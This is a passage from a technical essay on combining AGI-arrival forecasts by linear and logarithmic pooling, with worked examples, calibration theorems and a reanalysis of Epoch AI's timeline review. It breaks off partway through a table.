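Gneiting and Ranjan extend the result to whole distributions over a quantity such as an arrival date. Once the event has happened, each source's reading is the probability it had given to the event happening by the actual date. If AGI arrived at the end of 2035, the readings would be 72.5% for A, 50% for B and 22.5% for C. Over many events, a calibrated forecaster's readings are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, with a variance of 1/12. The pool's reading is the average of the sources' readings (here 48.3%). When calibrated sources'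 readings don't always coincide, their average varies less than the readings themselves, because a high reading from one source is often offset by a lower one from another. The pool's readings therefore have a variance below 1/12, and outcomes fall in the tails of its distribution less often than its probabilities imply.

The theorem requires every weight to be positive and the sources to differ at least sometimes. It also requires each source's readings to have a variance of 1/12 and cover the whole scale, which is a weaker condition than full calibration.

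An uncalibrated pool can still be a better forecast than the individual forecasts it averages. In the example with two clues, each analyst has an average Brier score of 0.21 and the pool scores 0.19. Forecasts that used both clues correctly (90%, 50% or 10%) would score 0.17, so averaging achieves half of the possible improvement.

The theorem gives the ministry reason to doubt the 33.3% but doesn't provide a replacement. To correct the figure, the ministry would need either to know how the sources' evidence overlaps or to have a record of past outcomes. Ranjan and Gneiting used such a record to fit the curve of their "beta-transformed" pool, but none exists for AGI forecasts.

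### When the sources are overconfident

The theorem assumes that each source's distribution already has the right width. Suppose instead that the two analysts exaggerate, forecasting 90% on a favourable clue and 10% on an unfavourable one. Each is badly overconfident, since the events they forecast at 90% happen only 70% of the time. But their average forecast is 90% when both clues are favourable, 50% when they conflict and 10% when both are unfavourable, which are exactly the right probabilities. Averaging widened the forecast enough to cancel the analysts' exaggeration.

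Hora found in data from experts in a large risk study that an equal-weight pool of overconfident experts could be better calibrated than the individuals. In training exercises, calibration improved quickly as the pool grew from one expert to five or six, and only modestly after that. Gneiting and Ranjan think this effect helps explain why linear pools do well in practice, where the pooled distributions are often too narrow.

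AGI forecasters may well be in this position. The 17-year difference between the survey's two question formats suggests that researchers' curves understate their uncertainty, because the same people would probably have drawn quite different curves if given the other format. This evidence is indirect, though, and Hora's experts weren't forecasting AGI.

The correction also works only if the sources' errors differ. If both exaggerating analysts see the same clue, they always agree, so the pool also gives 90% for events that happen 70% of the time. According to Wang and colleagues, whether a linear pool ends up too wide or too narrow depends on the number of forecasts, how overconfident they are and how much they disagree about the location of the distribution. AGI forecasters who have all read the same material might be very overconfident and disagree little, in which case their average would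 still be overconfident.

A *trimmed* pool, which Wang and colleagues also describe, drops some forecasts before averaging. Dropping the forecasts whose means are earliest and latest narrows the pool, while dropping the moderate ones widens it. With only three sources, trimming has a large effect. Removing A and C leaves only B's forecast, while removing B raises the pooled probability for 2030 to 35% and lowers the probability for 2060 to 80%. A bigger problem is that the person trimming has to know beforehand whether the pool is too wide or too narrow.

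### Small weights and far tails

Since no term in the average is negative, the pooled probability of an event can't fall below any one source's probability multiplied by its weight:

$$P(E)\ge w_i P_i(E).$$

Because of this floor, the pool's logarithmic score can never be worse than source i's by more than −ln w_i, which is 1.10 for each of three equally weighted sources. If one source assigns substantial probability to an early or late date, the pool can't rule that date out, even if the others assign it almost none.

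A drawback of linear pooling is that a source with a small weight can supply almost all of the probability in a tail. Suppose a fast source, with 95% of the weight, gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within five years and, if it hasn't arrived, a 50% chance in each further five years. A slow source, with the other 5%, follows the same pattern with periods of fifty years.

| | Fast source alone | Pool with 5% on the slow source |
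|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of AGI within | 5 years | 5.3 years |
| 90% chance within | 17 years | 20 years |
| 99% chance within | 33 years | 116 years |
| Probability of no AGI after 50 years | 0.1% | 2.6% |

The median hardly moves, but the 99% quantile moves by more than eighty years. The slow source accounts for 96% of the probability that AGI has not arrived after fifty years. At long enough horizons, the pool's tail is the slow source's tail multiplied by 0.05.

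Suppose the ministry also has a pension scheme meant for a world that still has no AGI in fifty years, and would keep funding it only if the chance of such a world were above 1%. If the slow source gets 5% of the weight, the pooled chance is 2.6% and the ministry keeps funding the scheme. If it gets 1%, the pooled chance is 0.6% and the ministry stops. The medians of the two pools are less than four months apart, so the ministry could not tell from the median that its decision depended on a weight it had probably chosen by intuition.

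## Logarithmic pooling and the geometric mean of odds

The *logarithmic pool* multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. It takes the weighted geometric mean of the sources' probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. With 95% of the weight on the fast source and 5% on the slow one, it gives a 0.13% chance of no AGI after fifty years, compared with 2.6% under the linear pool. This is below the ministry's 1% threshold, so the pension scheme would lose its funding. For the logarithmic pool to give 2.6%, the slow source would need a weight of about 53%.

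In the notation of the linear pool, the logarithmic pool gives outcome j the probability

$$P(j)=\frac{\prod_i P_i(j)^{w_i}}{\sum_k \prod_i P_i(k)^{w_i}},$$

where k runs over all the outcomes on the list. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, requires every source to give every outcome a probability above zero. With equal weights, the three invented sources combine as follows.

| | To end 2030 | 2031–2040 | 2041–2060 | Later or never | Total |
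|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 26.2% | 29.2% | 18.2% | 12.1% | 85.7% |
| Logarithmic pool (rescaled) | 30.6% | 34.1% | 21.2% | 14.1% | 100% |
| Linear pool, for comparison | 33.3% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 100% |

For the first column, the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1, which is 0.262. Dividing this by the total of 0.857 gives 30.6%. The cumulative probabilities are 30.6% by the end of 2030, 64.7% by 2040 and 85.9% by 2060. The pooled median falls in September 2036, two months later than in the linear pool, and the ministry still buys the safeguard.

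The logarithmic pool puts less probability at the ends of the timeline and more in the middle than the linear pool does. This is because a geometric mean falls further below the arithmetic mean the more its inputs differ, and A and C differ most in the first and last periods. The middle half of the distribution spans about 20 years in the logarithmic pool, compared with almost 23 in the linear pool.

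With only two outcomes, "AGI by 2030" and "no AGI by 2030", the formula simplifies. Dividing the pooled probability of the first by that of the second cancels the rescaling and leaves

$$\frac{P}{1-P}=\prod_i\left(\frac{P_i}{1-P_i}\right)^{w_i}.$$

The pooled odds are the geometric mean of the sources' odds, so the pooled log odds are the average of their log odds. For A, B and C, the log odds of 0.41, −0.85 and −2.20 average to −0.88, which converts to a probability of 29.3%.

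But the same rule, applied to the same sources and the same date, gave 30.6% a moment ago.

### Three answers for one decade

The results differ because the first calculation used four periods, while the second merged the last three into "no AGI by 2030". Pettigrew and Weisberg stress in *Geometric Pooling* that the pool is defined only relative to a specified *partition*, a list of outcomes of which exactly one will happen.

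With the four-period list, the geometric means for the last three periods add up to 59.5%. If we merge those periods first, A gives the merged outcome 40%, B gives it 70% and C gives it 90%, with a geometric mean of 63.2%. Merging hides a disagreement, because A expects AGI soon after 2030 if it hasn't arrived by then, while C puts much more probability on the far future. That disagreement no longer lowers the pooled probability of the later periods, so they gain and the years up to 2030 lose. By Hölder's inequality, the geometric mean for a merged outcome is never less than the sum of the geometric means for its parts, and the two are equal only if all the sources divide the group in the same proportions.

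Many analysts apply the geometric mean of odds to the cumulative probabilities, one date at a time. This merges all arrival times before the date into one outcome and all later ones into another, so each date uses a different partition.

| Cumulative probability | By end 2030 | By end 2040 | By end 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool over the four periods | 30.6% | 64.7% | 85.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds, date by date | 29.3% | 65.8% | 87.2% |

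Both rows describe coherent arrival distributions. The first gives 2031–2040 a probability of 34.1%, and the second gives it 36.5% (65.8% minus 29.3%). Treating arrival in 2031–2040 as a yes-or-no question and taking the geometric mean of the sources' odds gives 29.6%. Doing this for all four periods produces probabilities that add up to only 90%, so they must be rescaled to form a distribution.

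If the safeguard were worth its price only when the probability was above 30%, the ministry would buy it under the four-period pool but not under the date-by-date one. The logarithmic pool also depends on how the distant future is divided. Suppose the sources split "later or never" into "2061–2100" and "after 2100 or never", with A putting 4% and 1% on the two parts, B 5% and 5%, and C 5% and 30%. The logarithmic pool's probability for 2030 rises from 30.6% to 31.4%, even though no source has changed its forecast for any date before 2061, while the linear pool's probability stays the same.

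An analyst could try to avoid the choice by treating every instant as a separate outcome. *Choosing the weights for the logarithmic pooling of probability distributions* (de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2018) gives the rule for continuous distributions, with densities in place of probabilities and an integral in place of the sum. For A, B and C this gives the same answer as the four periods, but only because all three spread their probability evenly within each dated period. Real forecasters don't, and many publish only a few quantiles. The analyst then has to fit a curve between those quantiles, and the pool will depend on the curve's shape in years for which the forecaster gave no number.

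"We took the geometric mean of odds" is therefore an incomplete description of a pooled timeline. Atkinson specifies that he started from the individual forecasts behind Samotsvety (2023), fitted a gamma distribution (a flexible curve for waiting times) to each, and took the geometric mean of the odds date by date. The forecasts were for a system able to pass a demanding Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts. The pooled probability was 28% by 2030, 59% by 2050 and 89% by 2100.

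Atkinson was updating Epoch AI's review of timelines, which used a weighted geometric mean of odds for judgement-based forecasts and a weighted linear average for model-based ones. The review's five judgement-based forecasts combined to 57% by 2050 and 88% by 2100. With the same weights, a linear pool would also give 57% by 2050, but 85% by 2100. Much of that gap comes from Ajeya Cotra's 97% for 2100, which is much further from the other four forecasts in log odds than in probability. These figures date from early 2023 and mix several definitions of the event, so they are now useful mainly as an example of the arithmetic.

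### A year without AGI

A pooled forecast needs updating when a year passes without AGI. Suppose 2030 ends and AGI hasn't arrived. The ministry can take its old pooled distribution, delete the years up to 2030 and rescale the rest. Or it can ask A, B and C to update their own forecasts the same way, then pool the results. Their updated probabilities of AGI arriving in 2031–2040 would be 62.5%, 57.1% and 27.8%.

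| Probability of 2031–2040, given no AGI by 2030 | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Logarithmic pool over the four periods | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds, date by date | 51.6% | 48.7% |

A pooling rule is *externally Bayesian* if it gives the same result whether the forecasts are pooled before or after updating. Genest, McConway and Schervish, in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, credit the term to Madansky (1964). To an outsider, a group that pools this way looks like a single person updating by Bayes' rule. Without this property, two departments of the ministry could start from the same three forecasts, learn the same fact and end up with different numbers because one pooled before learning it and the other afterwards.

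The logarithmic pool has the property because of how it treats *likelihoods*. Let L(j) be the probability of the new evidence if outcome j is the true one, and suppose all the sources agree on it. Updating multiplies each source's probability for j by L(j) and rescales. The weighted geometric mean of the updated probabilities is then proportional to

$$\prod_i \big(P_i(j)\,L(j)\big)^{w_i}=L(j)\prod_i P_i(j)^{w_i},$$

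because the weights add up to one. The right-hand side is the old geometric mean multiplied by L(j), which is what updating the pool would have produced. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that, under certain regularity conditions, no other formula has this property.

The date-by-date version also averages log odds, but it fails because the proof requires the sources to share a likelihood. On the four-period list they do, since the news "no AGI by 2030" has a likelihood of zero for the first period and one for each of the others. For the date 2040, however, the list contains only "AGI by 2040" and "no AGI by 2040". The probability of no AGI by 2030, given that AGI arrives by 2040, is 29% under A's forecast, 57% under B's and 71% under C's. The sources no longer agree on the likelihood, so the proof doesn't apply. Anyone who wants to use external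 Bayesianity to defend a date-by-date pool would first have to switch to a fixed list of periods.

Benchmark results raise a similar difficulty. Suppose all three sources agreed that a certain result was twice as likely if AGI was going to arrive by 2030 as it was otherwise. The logarithmic pool would rise from 30.6% to 46.9% whether the ministry pooled or updated first, while the linear pool would give 50% if the ministry pooled first and 46.4% if it updated first. But the RAND review found that AGI forecasters often disagree about what the same data mean. A year without AGI is a rare piece of evidence they should interpret the same way, provided they agree that AGI hasn't arrived, and more than a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought it already had.

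### Whether the weights should move

C gave a 90% chance to what happened by the end of 2030, and A gave it only 40%, so C should surely gain some weight. This is a serious objection to treating external Bayesianity as a virtue.

In the lottery behind the linear pool, each weight is the probability that the analyst should be drawing from that source, so the weights should be updated by Bayes' rule. The new weights are proportional to 40, 70 and 90, or 20%, 35% and 45%. Averaging the updated forecasts with these weights gives 45.0% for 2031–2040, the same as pooling first, so the linear pool passes the test if the weights are updated too. On this view, the 49.1% was wrong because it was calculated without using what the evidence had revealed about the sources, and the logarithmic pool's 49.2% has the same flaw. Giving the logarithmic pool the new weights lowers its result to 44.9%, but then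 the order of pooling and updating matters again.

The best reply is that the weights in a logarithmic pool are exponents that set how strongly the pool responds to each source, not probabilities that one source is right and the others wrong. Bayes' rule therefore gives no formula for changing them. A's mistake, the 60% it gave to the years up to 2030, is also already gone from its updated forecast. That forecast keeps only A's view of how likely the later periods are relative to one another, which the analyst may still find as informative as C's.

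A single year is weak evidence about the sources. If 2027 passes without AGI, the linear pool's weights only move from a third each to 30.9%, 33.6% and 35.5%. The reply is harder to defend over longer periods. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2040, A will have given that outcome a 15% chance and C 65%, and an analyst would need a good reason to keep weighting them equally. Whether the reply succeeds depends on whether the sources are rival hypotheses or each reflect part of the evidence.

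Theory offers little help in adjusting the exponents that weight each forecast when there is no track record. de Carvalho and colleagues compared three methods on four experts' opinions about how reliable a piece of equipment was. The first chose the weights that made the pool as uninformative as possible, which put all the weight on one expert. The second minimised the total distance between the pool and the individual opinions, which put 96% on the same expert. The third treated the weights themselves as uncertain and produced nearly equal weights. The three pooled distributions were still similar. de Carvalho and colleagues expect this when the opinions aren't radically different, but AGI forecasts often are.

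### One source's veto

Because the pool multiplies probabilities, any source that gives an outcome zero probability makes the pooled probability zero too. If C moved its 10% for the years up to 2030 into the following decade, the product for the first period would be 0.6 × 0.3 × 0, and the pooled probability would be zero whatever probabilities A and B gave. Lowering C's weight wouldn't change this, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so C would have to be removed altogether. If each outcome has at least one source that rules it out, all the products are zero and the pool is undefined. Pettigrew and Weisberg therefore require at least one outcome to which every source gives some probability.

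Very small probabilities have a milder version of the same effect. The next table moves most of C's near-term probability to 2031–2040 and leaves A and B unchanged.

| C's probability for the years to 2030 | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool over the four periods |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (original) | 33.3% | 30.6% |
| 1% | 30.3% | 16.3% |
| 0.1% | 30.0% | 8.2% |
| 0.01% | 30.0% | 4.0% |
| 0% | 30.0% | 0% |

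A ministry using the linear pool buys the safeguard in every row. With the logarithmic pool, it buys only in the first row, and C can block the purchase by forecasting 1%, even though A still forecasts 60% and B 30%.

Forecasters often write 0% when they mean "less than half a percent", so an analyst may decide to raise all zeros to some minimum. But the pooled probability in the table is 16.3% with a minimum of 1% and 8.2% with a minimum of 0.1%, and C's answer gives no basis for choosing between them. Fitting a smooth curve to each forecast, as Atkinson did, removes exact zeros for future dates, but the size of the early probabilities then depends on the curve's formula. Samotsvety (2022) instead dropped the highest and lowest forecasts before taking the geometric mean of odds, which gave a 32% chance of AGI within twenty years. This removes only one extremely low forecast, so if two forecasters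 both said 0.01%, one of their answers would still be in the pool.

*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) describes a guarantee for the logarithmic pool. Adopting the forecast of a randomly chosen source would, on average, earn the mean of the sources' logarithmic scores. Of all possible forecasts, the logarithmic pool guarantees the largest improvement on that mean. For A, B and C, the improvement is 0.155 in all four periods, while the linear pool's improvement ranges from 0.03 if AGI arrives in 2031–2040 to 0.32 if it arrives later than 2060 or never. But the guarantee is only relative to the mean. If C gave a 0% chance of AGI by 2030 and it arrived by then, C's score would be infinitely bad, as would the mean and the logarithmic pool's score. The linear pool would score 1.20.

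Neyman and Roughgarden argue that it is wise to let one source move the pooled forecast this far if the sources are calibrated. When one calibrated expert gives an event a 0.1% chance and another gives it 50%, the first must have strong evidence, while the second may have none. Logarithmic pooling puts the probability at about 3%, and linear pooling puts it at about 25%.

Their algorithm for learning weights from past results relies on the experts being calibrated. If they aren't, the expert with the most weight could give almost no chance to something that then happens, and the loss could be too large for later rounds to make up. Slightly weaker calibration is enough, as long as no expert understates a probability by more than a fixed factor. An expert who says 0.1% when 0.3% would be right does limited damage. Nobody can check this condition for AGI dates, and the AI Futures model's apparent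 miss on the speed-up in AI progress is some reason to doubt that it holds.

Neyman illustrates the favourable case with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing and reports probabilities of 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98% for the three beds. The other looks under the second bed, sees nothing and reports 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%.

| | Bed 1 | Bed 2 | Bed 3 |
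|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Logarithmic pool | 2.7% | 2.7% | 94.6% |

Anyone who knew what both experts had seen would be almost certain of the third bed. The linear pool leaves its probability at 50%, but the logarithmic pool comes close to that level of certainty, because each expert's near-zero probability lowers the pooled probability of a bed the other hadn't checked.

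Pettigrew and Weisberg discuss a version with exact zeros. Two people share the same prior probabilities for a pair of coin tosses. One sees the first toss land heads, and the other sees the second land tails. The logarithmic pool over the four possible sequences correctly gives heads-tails 100%, while the linear pool gives it a third. They don't think this is much evidence for logarithmic pooling, because other formulas, including one based on the harmonic mean, also get the example right. And a person who has heard the other's full list of probabilities can work out from the zeros what the other saw, without pooling.

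The same arithmetic can look much less sensible on a timeline. The two earlier bell curves, centred on 2030 and 2050, each give the four years around 2040 about 0.4%, and so does their linear pool. Their logarithmic pool is a single bell curve centred on 2040, as narrow as the original two, and it gives those four years almost 50%. If the first source has solid evidence against the late dates and the second has solid evidence against the early ones, the pool is right to favour the dates around 2040, which fit both sets of evidence. But if the sources hold two different theories of AI progress, one of which is roughly right, the ministry would be preparing for a date that neither theory predicts.

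## Rival hypotheses or partly informed witnesses

Whether the ministry should prepare for 2040, or for both 2030 and 2050, depends on why its sources disagree. Suppose first that they hold rival models and exactly one of those models is right. Let M_i be the hypothesis that it is source i's. The law of total probability then gives

$$P(E)=\sum_i P(M_i)\,P(E\mid M_i),$$

which is the linear pool, with each weight equal to the probability that the source is right. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay about this choice, describes when the formula applies to experts. One expert is well calibrated and uses all the available information, the others add nothing useful, and nobody can tell which expert is the good one, even after seeing the forecasts.

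### Adding up separate evidence

Now suppose instead that the sources are like witnesses who each saw part of what happened. They started from the same prior probability, with log odds ℓ_0, and each then saw different evidence, which moved their log odds to ℓ_i. If the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, Bayes' rule adds up the movements:

$$\ell=\ell_0+\sum_i(\ell_i-\ell_0).$$

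The result depends heavily on the prior. For AGI by the end of 2030, the probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% from A, B and C combine as follows.

| Shared prior | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 85% |
| 30% | 28% |
| 50% | 7% |

If the sources started from a 10% prior, C learned nothing, while A and B found evidence for early arrival. If they started from 50%, B and C found evidence against it, and A found only weak evidence for it. The ministry therefore needs to know what its sources believed before they saw their evidence, but AGI forecasters seldom report this.

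The geometric mean of odds averages the movements instead of adding them, so the prior cancels out:

$$\ell_0+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(\ell_i-\ell_0)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i.$$

That makes the rule easy to use, but each source's evidence counts for only 1/n of its strength. Neyman and Roughgarden accordingly describe logarithmic pooling as averaging the experts' Bayesian evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg illustrate the loss with two people who have the same prior and toss a coin of unknown bias 100 times each. One gets 70 heads and the other gets 30. A linear pool of their updated distributions for the bias has two peaks, although the 200 tosses together point to a fair coin. The logarithmic pool has one peak in the right place, but it is as wide as if they had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses rather than 100 in 200. Multiplying the distributions without the fractional exponents recovers all the evidence,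 but if the two people toss and pool repeatedly, they count the early tosses again each time.

The witness reading supports working in log odds more clearly than it supports averaging them. Neyman gives a condition under which a weighted sum of log odds is optimal. With independent signals and a 50% prior, the condition is that the weights make every signal count exactly once. If there are three signals and each of three witnesses knows a different pair, each witness needs a weight of a half, for a total of 1.5. The geometric mean of the odds would use weights of a third and give a forecast too close to 50%.

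Averaging log odds isn't always best, even when each forecaster has only part of the evidence. Suppose two people again toss a coin 100 times each, getting 90 heads and 50 heads. Starting from a uniform prior over the bias, they forecast heads on the next toss at 89% and 50%. Someone who had seen all 200 tosses would forecast 70%. The linear pool also gives 70%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 74%. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that, for equal samples and a wide family of priors, geometrically pooling the two distributions for the bias gives the same forecast for the next toss as linearly averaging the two forecasts. Neyman also describes partial-information setups where a linear combination is the Bayesian answer.

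In the coin example, unlike the earlier one about the monster under the bed, the tosses are evidence about a rate, and the next toss is still a matter of chance even for someone who knows that rate exactly. Some evidence about AGI also concerns a rate, such as estimates of how often major breakthroughs happen. Other evidence bears more directly on whether AGI will arrive by 2030. For example, an engineer who has seen a nearly finished system knows something that no study of past breakthroughs would reveal.

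### The argument over extreme forecasts

Advocates of the geometric mean of odds cite its accuracy, its external Bayesianity and its treatment of extreme forecasts. To illustrate its treatment of extreme forecasts, they give the example of an outsider who gives an event a 10% chance and an insider with privileged information who lowers a forecast from 0.1% to 0.01%. The linear pool stays at about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%.

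However, the example assumes that the insider knows more, and anyone who knew that should give the insider more weight under either rule. *Average probabilities, not log odds* also argues that an extreme probability does not always reflect strong evidence. For example, two experts might forecast a sequence of 20 coin tosses. The first gives every sequence the same chance, about one in a million, while the second gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The first expert's probability for that sequence is more extreme, but only the second expert claims to know something remarkable. For that sequence, the linear pool gives 5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 0.03%. If the first expert simply reported the prior, the formula for adding evidence gives 10%, so the linear pool is much closer.

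The essay's main objection to averaging log odds is the partition problem. If exactly one of three events will happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others, symmetry requires a third for each event, but averaging the log odds gives each 32.5%. That's a good reason to fix the list of outcomes beforehand, but I don't think it supports the essay's claim that averaging log odds is never right.

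A simulation in the comments is a counterexample to that claim. A probability starts at 50% and drifts as news arrives, until the event resolves. Several experts each look at it once, at a random time, and report what they see. All of them are calibrated, and whoever looked last knows everything the others know. Averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities over a wide range of settings, and the advantage was larger when the news was more dramatic. The essay's author first objected that the experts were overconfident, then withdrew the objection.

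To see why in a simplified case, suppose there is only one piece of news, which moves the probability from 50% to either 99% or 1%, and two experts report 50% and 99%. The second expert must have seen the news, so the right answer is 99%. The linear pool gives 74.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 91%. One expert does have all the information, as the argument for linear pooling requires, but the forecasts show which one, so equal weights are wrong. Averaging log odds partly corrects for this by giving the more extreme forecast more influence.

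But extreme forecasts can't always be trusted in this way, as two other examples from the comments show. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The linear pool is about one in a hundred, which would make the ticket worth buying. The geometric mean of odds is about one in 20 million, which is more sensible. In the second, ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine work from the length of the sequence and again say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of a common virus and says one in ten. This time the tenth person is right, but a formula that uses only the numbers gives the same answer as before, so it can't be right in both cases.

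Another counterexample concerns two surveyors who estimate the chance that a holiday flat will collapse tonight. One says 50%, and the other says 0.00000000001%. The linear pool gives 25%, while the geometric mean of odds gives about one in three million. The second figure is low enough to stay, but few people would sleep in a building that a surveyor gave a 50% chance of collapsing.

The usual reply is that neither estimate is believable. A building with a 50% chance of collapsing each night would almost certainly have collapsed before the guests arrived, and the other estimate implies an average lifetime of about 27 billion years. The 25% is doubtful too, since almost no holiday flat is that dangerous. But the case for leaving doesn't depend on equal weights. Even a 1% chance that the pessimist is right means a 0.5% chance of collapse tonight, which is far too high. Treating the surveyors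 as rival hypotheses also gives sensible results as the nights pass. If they start with equal weights and the building survives the first night, the pessimist's weight falls to a third, and after ten such nights it is about 0.1%.

The essay and some of the commenters also argue that we should average probabilities because decisions depend on them. An expected value is indeed linear in the probability, but the ministry needs the right probability before it can calculate one. It can't work out how to combine the sources' information from how it plans to use the result.

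### Epoch AI's two pools

*Literature review of TAI timelines* (Jsevillamol, keith_wynroe and Atkinson, 2023), the source of the earlier figures for pooled judgements, is a practical test of the two readings. It separated forecasts produced by explicit models from forecasts based on people's judgement. ("TAI" is transformative AI, which the review treats together with AGI.) Eight staff members at Epoch AI, the research group behind the review, then weighted the sources in each group. The table is a rare published case of a team applying different pooling rules to different kinds of source and giving its reasons.

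| Source | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Average weight | Range of staff weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | | | |
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 |
| Insights-based model | 4% | 8% | 15% | 0.03 | 0–0.15 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 0.03 | 0–0.07 |
| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | 21% | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 |
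| **Judgements** | | | | | |
| AI Impacts survey (2022) | 12% | 40% | 74% | 0.08 | 0.01–0.18 |
| Metaculus | 29% | 63% | 83% | 0.23 | 0.14–0.40 |
| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% | 0.40 | 0.24–0.55 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 15% | 60% | 97% | 0.17 | 0.05–0.47 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 67% | 0.12 | 0.02–0.25 |

Cotra's biological anchors model uses brains and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, then estimates when someone could afford it. The semi-informative priors model treats AI research as a series of failed trials and estimates how likely the next ones are to succeed. The other models extrapolate the rate of important discoveries, the technology for emulating a human brain, and past jumps in economic growth.

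Epoch AI pooled the models linearly because each starts from different assumptions, so the law of total probability applies, with each model's weight as the credence in its assumptions. It pooled the judgements using the geometric mean of odds, which it regarded as best practice for forecasters' all-things-considered views. The results below come from applying both rules to the printed percentages and average weights.

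| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, as published (linear) | 8% | 27% | 54% |
| Models, linear from the table | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Models, geometric mean of odds from the table | 6% | 24% | 51% |
| Judgements, as published (geometric) | 25% | 57% | 88% |
| Judgements, linear from the table | 24% | 57% | 85% |
| Judgements, geometric mean of odds from the table | 24% | 57% | 88% |

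The published figures differ slightly because Epoch AI first fitted a gamma curve to each source and then pooled the curves. The models' 8% by 2030 couldn't have come from averaging the printed percentages, since 8% is the highest figure in that column and the others would have lowered the average. The eight staff weights for biological anchors average 0.52 rather than the published 0.50, and using 0.52 would raise the linear figure for 2050 by less than a percentage point.

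For the dates in the table, the pooled timelines are more sensitive to the weights than to the pooling method, although Epoch AI remarks that the method matters more, especially for the models. Switching rules changes the models' probability for 2050 by about five percentage points, while using one staff member's weights at a time with the linear rule gives 16% to 41%. By 2100, the two rules agree at 51%, while the individual weights give 33% to 69%. The judgements are less sensitive to both choices. By 2050, the rules agree to within a tenth of a percentage point, and the individual weights give 54% to 59% with the linear rule.

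The remark is more plausible for late quantiles. The linear pool of the models reaches 90% only in 3022, because the models with long tails have almost half the weight. A geometric mean of odds would probably reach 90% centuries earlier. The gamma curve for biological anchors has a tail that shrinks roughly exponentially, so its log odds keep rising and eventually dominate the average. For a decision about this century, though, the choice of whose weights to use matters more than the pooling method, and the choice between the models and the judgements matters even more. Epoch AI didn't combine the two groups. Its published probabilities for 2050 are 27% for the models and 57% for the judgements.

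Its argument for pooling the models linearly also has a gap, because the five models aren't mutually exclusive. Biological anchors could be right about the computation needed for AI while the emulation model is right about scanning brains. The first successful route would then determine the arrival date. If the two routes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded by 2050 would be 1 − 0.53 × 0.75, or 60%. No linear pool of the two models could produce that figure, because it is higher than either model's own. (Epoch AI suspects that progress on the two routes is correlated, which would change the figure.) All five models could also be wrong. If the staff had reserved a 20% chance for that, the pooled probability for 2050 would lie between 23% and 43%, depending on how likely they thought arrival by 2050 was if all five were wrong.

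Epoch AI set the weights for the judgements by asking its staff how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated. That question would suit a linear pool in which one expert is good, but several forecasters can be well calibrated at once, and the weights in a geometric mean are exponents rather than probabilities. The choice of pooling rule makes little difference to the combined judgements before 2100.

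### Surveys, platforms and insiders

If forecasters disagree only because each has seen part of the evidence, their forecasts should converge once they share everything they know. If they hold rival theories, the disagreement should persist. Few published AGI forecasts come with such a test, but the RAND review found that colleagues looking at the same data reach very different conclusions, which suggests that private evidence explains only part of the disagreement.

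Neither reading fits a survey of researchers particularly well. Respondents know different subfields, but the 17-year effect of the question format suggests that much of the variation in their answers is noise. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* models this by assuming that every forecaster reports the true log odds plus a random error. With enough forecasters, averaging log odds then recovers the right answer, while averaging probabilities doesn't. If the true probability is 10% and the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 in log odds, the average probability converges to about 17%. But the model depends on the errors being symmetrical in log odds, and a few respondents who carelessly answer 0% would ruin the log odds average. Atkinson fitted curves to the Samotsvety forecasts, an idea he took from the AI Impacts surveys, but didn't adopt their linear averaging. That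 is reasonable, since eight experienced forecasters who have thought about the question for a while are less likely to give a careless zero than one of 1,714 survey respondents.

Members of a forecasting platform are closer to witnesses. They give all-things-considered forecasts, and each may have noticed something that the others missed. But they can also read one another's arguments, and a reader commenting on *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence* assumes that the Metaculus estimate already incorporates the models and other people's forecasts. So it would be a mistake to add up the members' log odds as if each had separate evidence.

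A company insider has seen unreleased models, and so is a witness about the next year or two. Beyond that, the insider's forecast depends increasingly on a theory, such as that larger training runs will be enough to reach AGI. Seeing the next model wouldn't persuade an outsider who rejects that theory, so the two disagree about 2040 mostly because they hold rival hypotheses. Insiders usually give a single date, which doesn't show how much of the forecast comes from private evidence and how much from theory.

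### When both readings apply

If some sources share a theory and others reject it, a natural compromise is to combine log odds within each theory and then average the results linearly. *Occam's Razor in Pooling of Probability Densities* (Kárný, 2026) derives a rule with this structure. The rule divides the possible values into regions, takes a weighted geometric mean of the compatible distributions in each region, and combines the regions linearly. It reduces to the logarithmic pool when there is a single region, and to the linear pool when there is one source per region and no overlap. Kárný has in mind cases such as echo chambers that barely overlap. AGI forecasts usually overlap across the whole timeline, so the analyst would have to group them by theory instead of by region, which the derivation doesn't cover.

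For the invented sources and the yes-or-no question of AGI by the end of 2030, the grouping makes a considerable difference.

| Sources that share a theory | Geometric mean of their odds | Source with the rival theory | Pool, equal weight per theory | Pool, equal weight per source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
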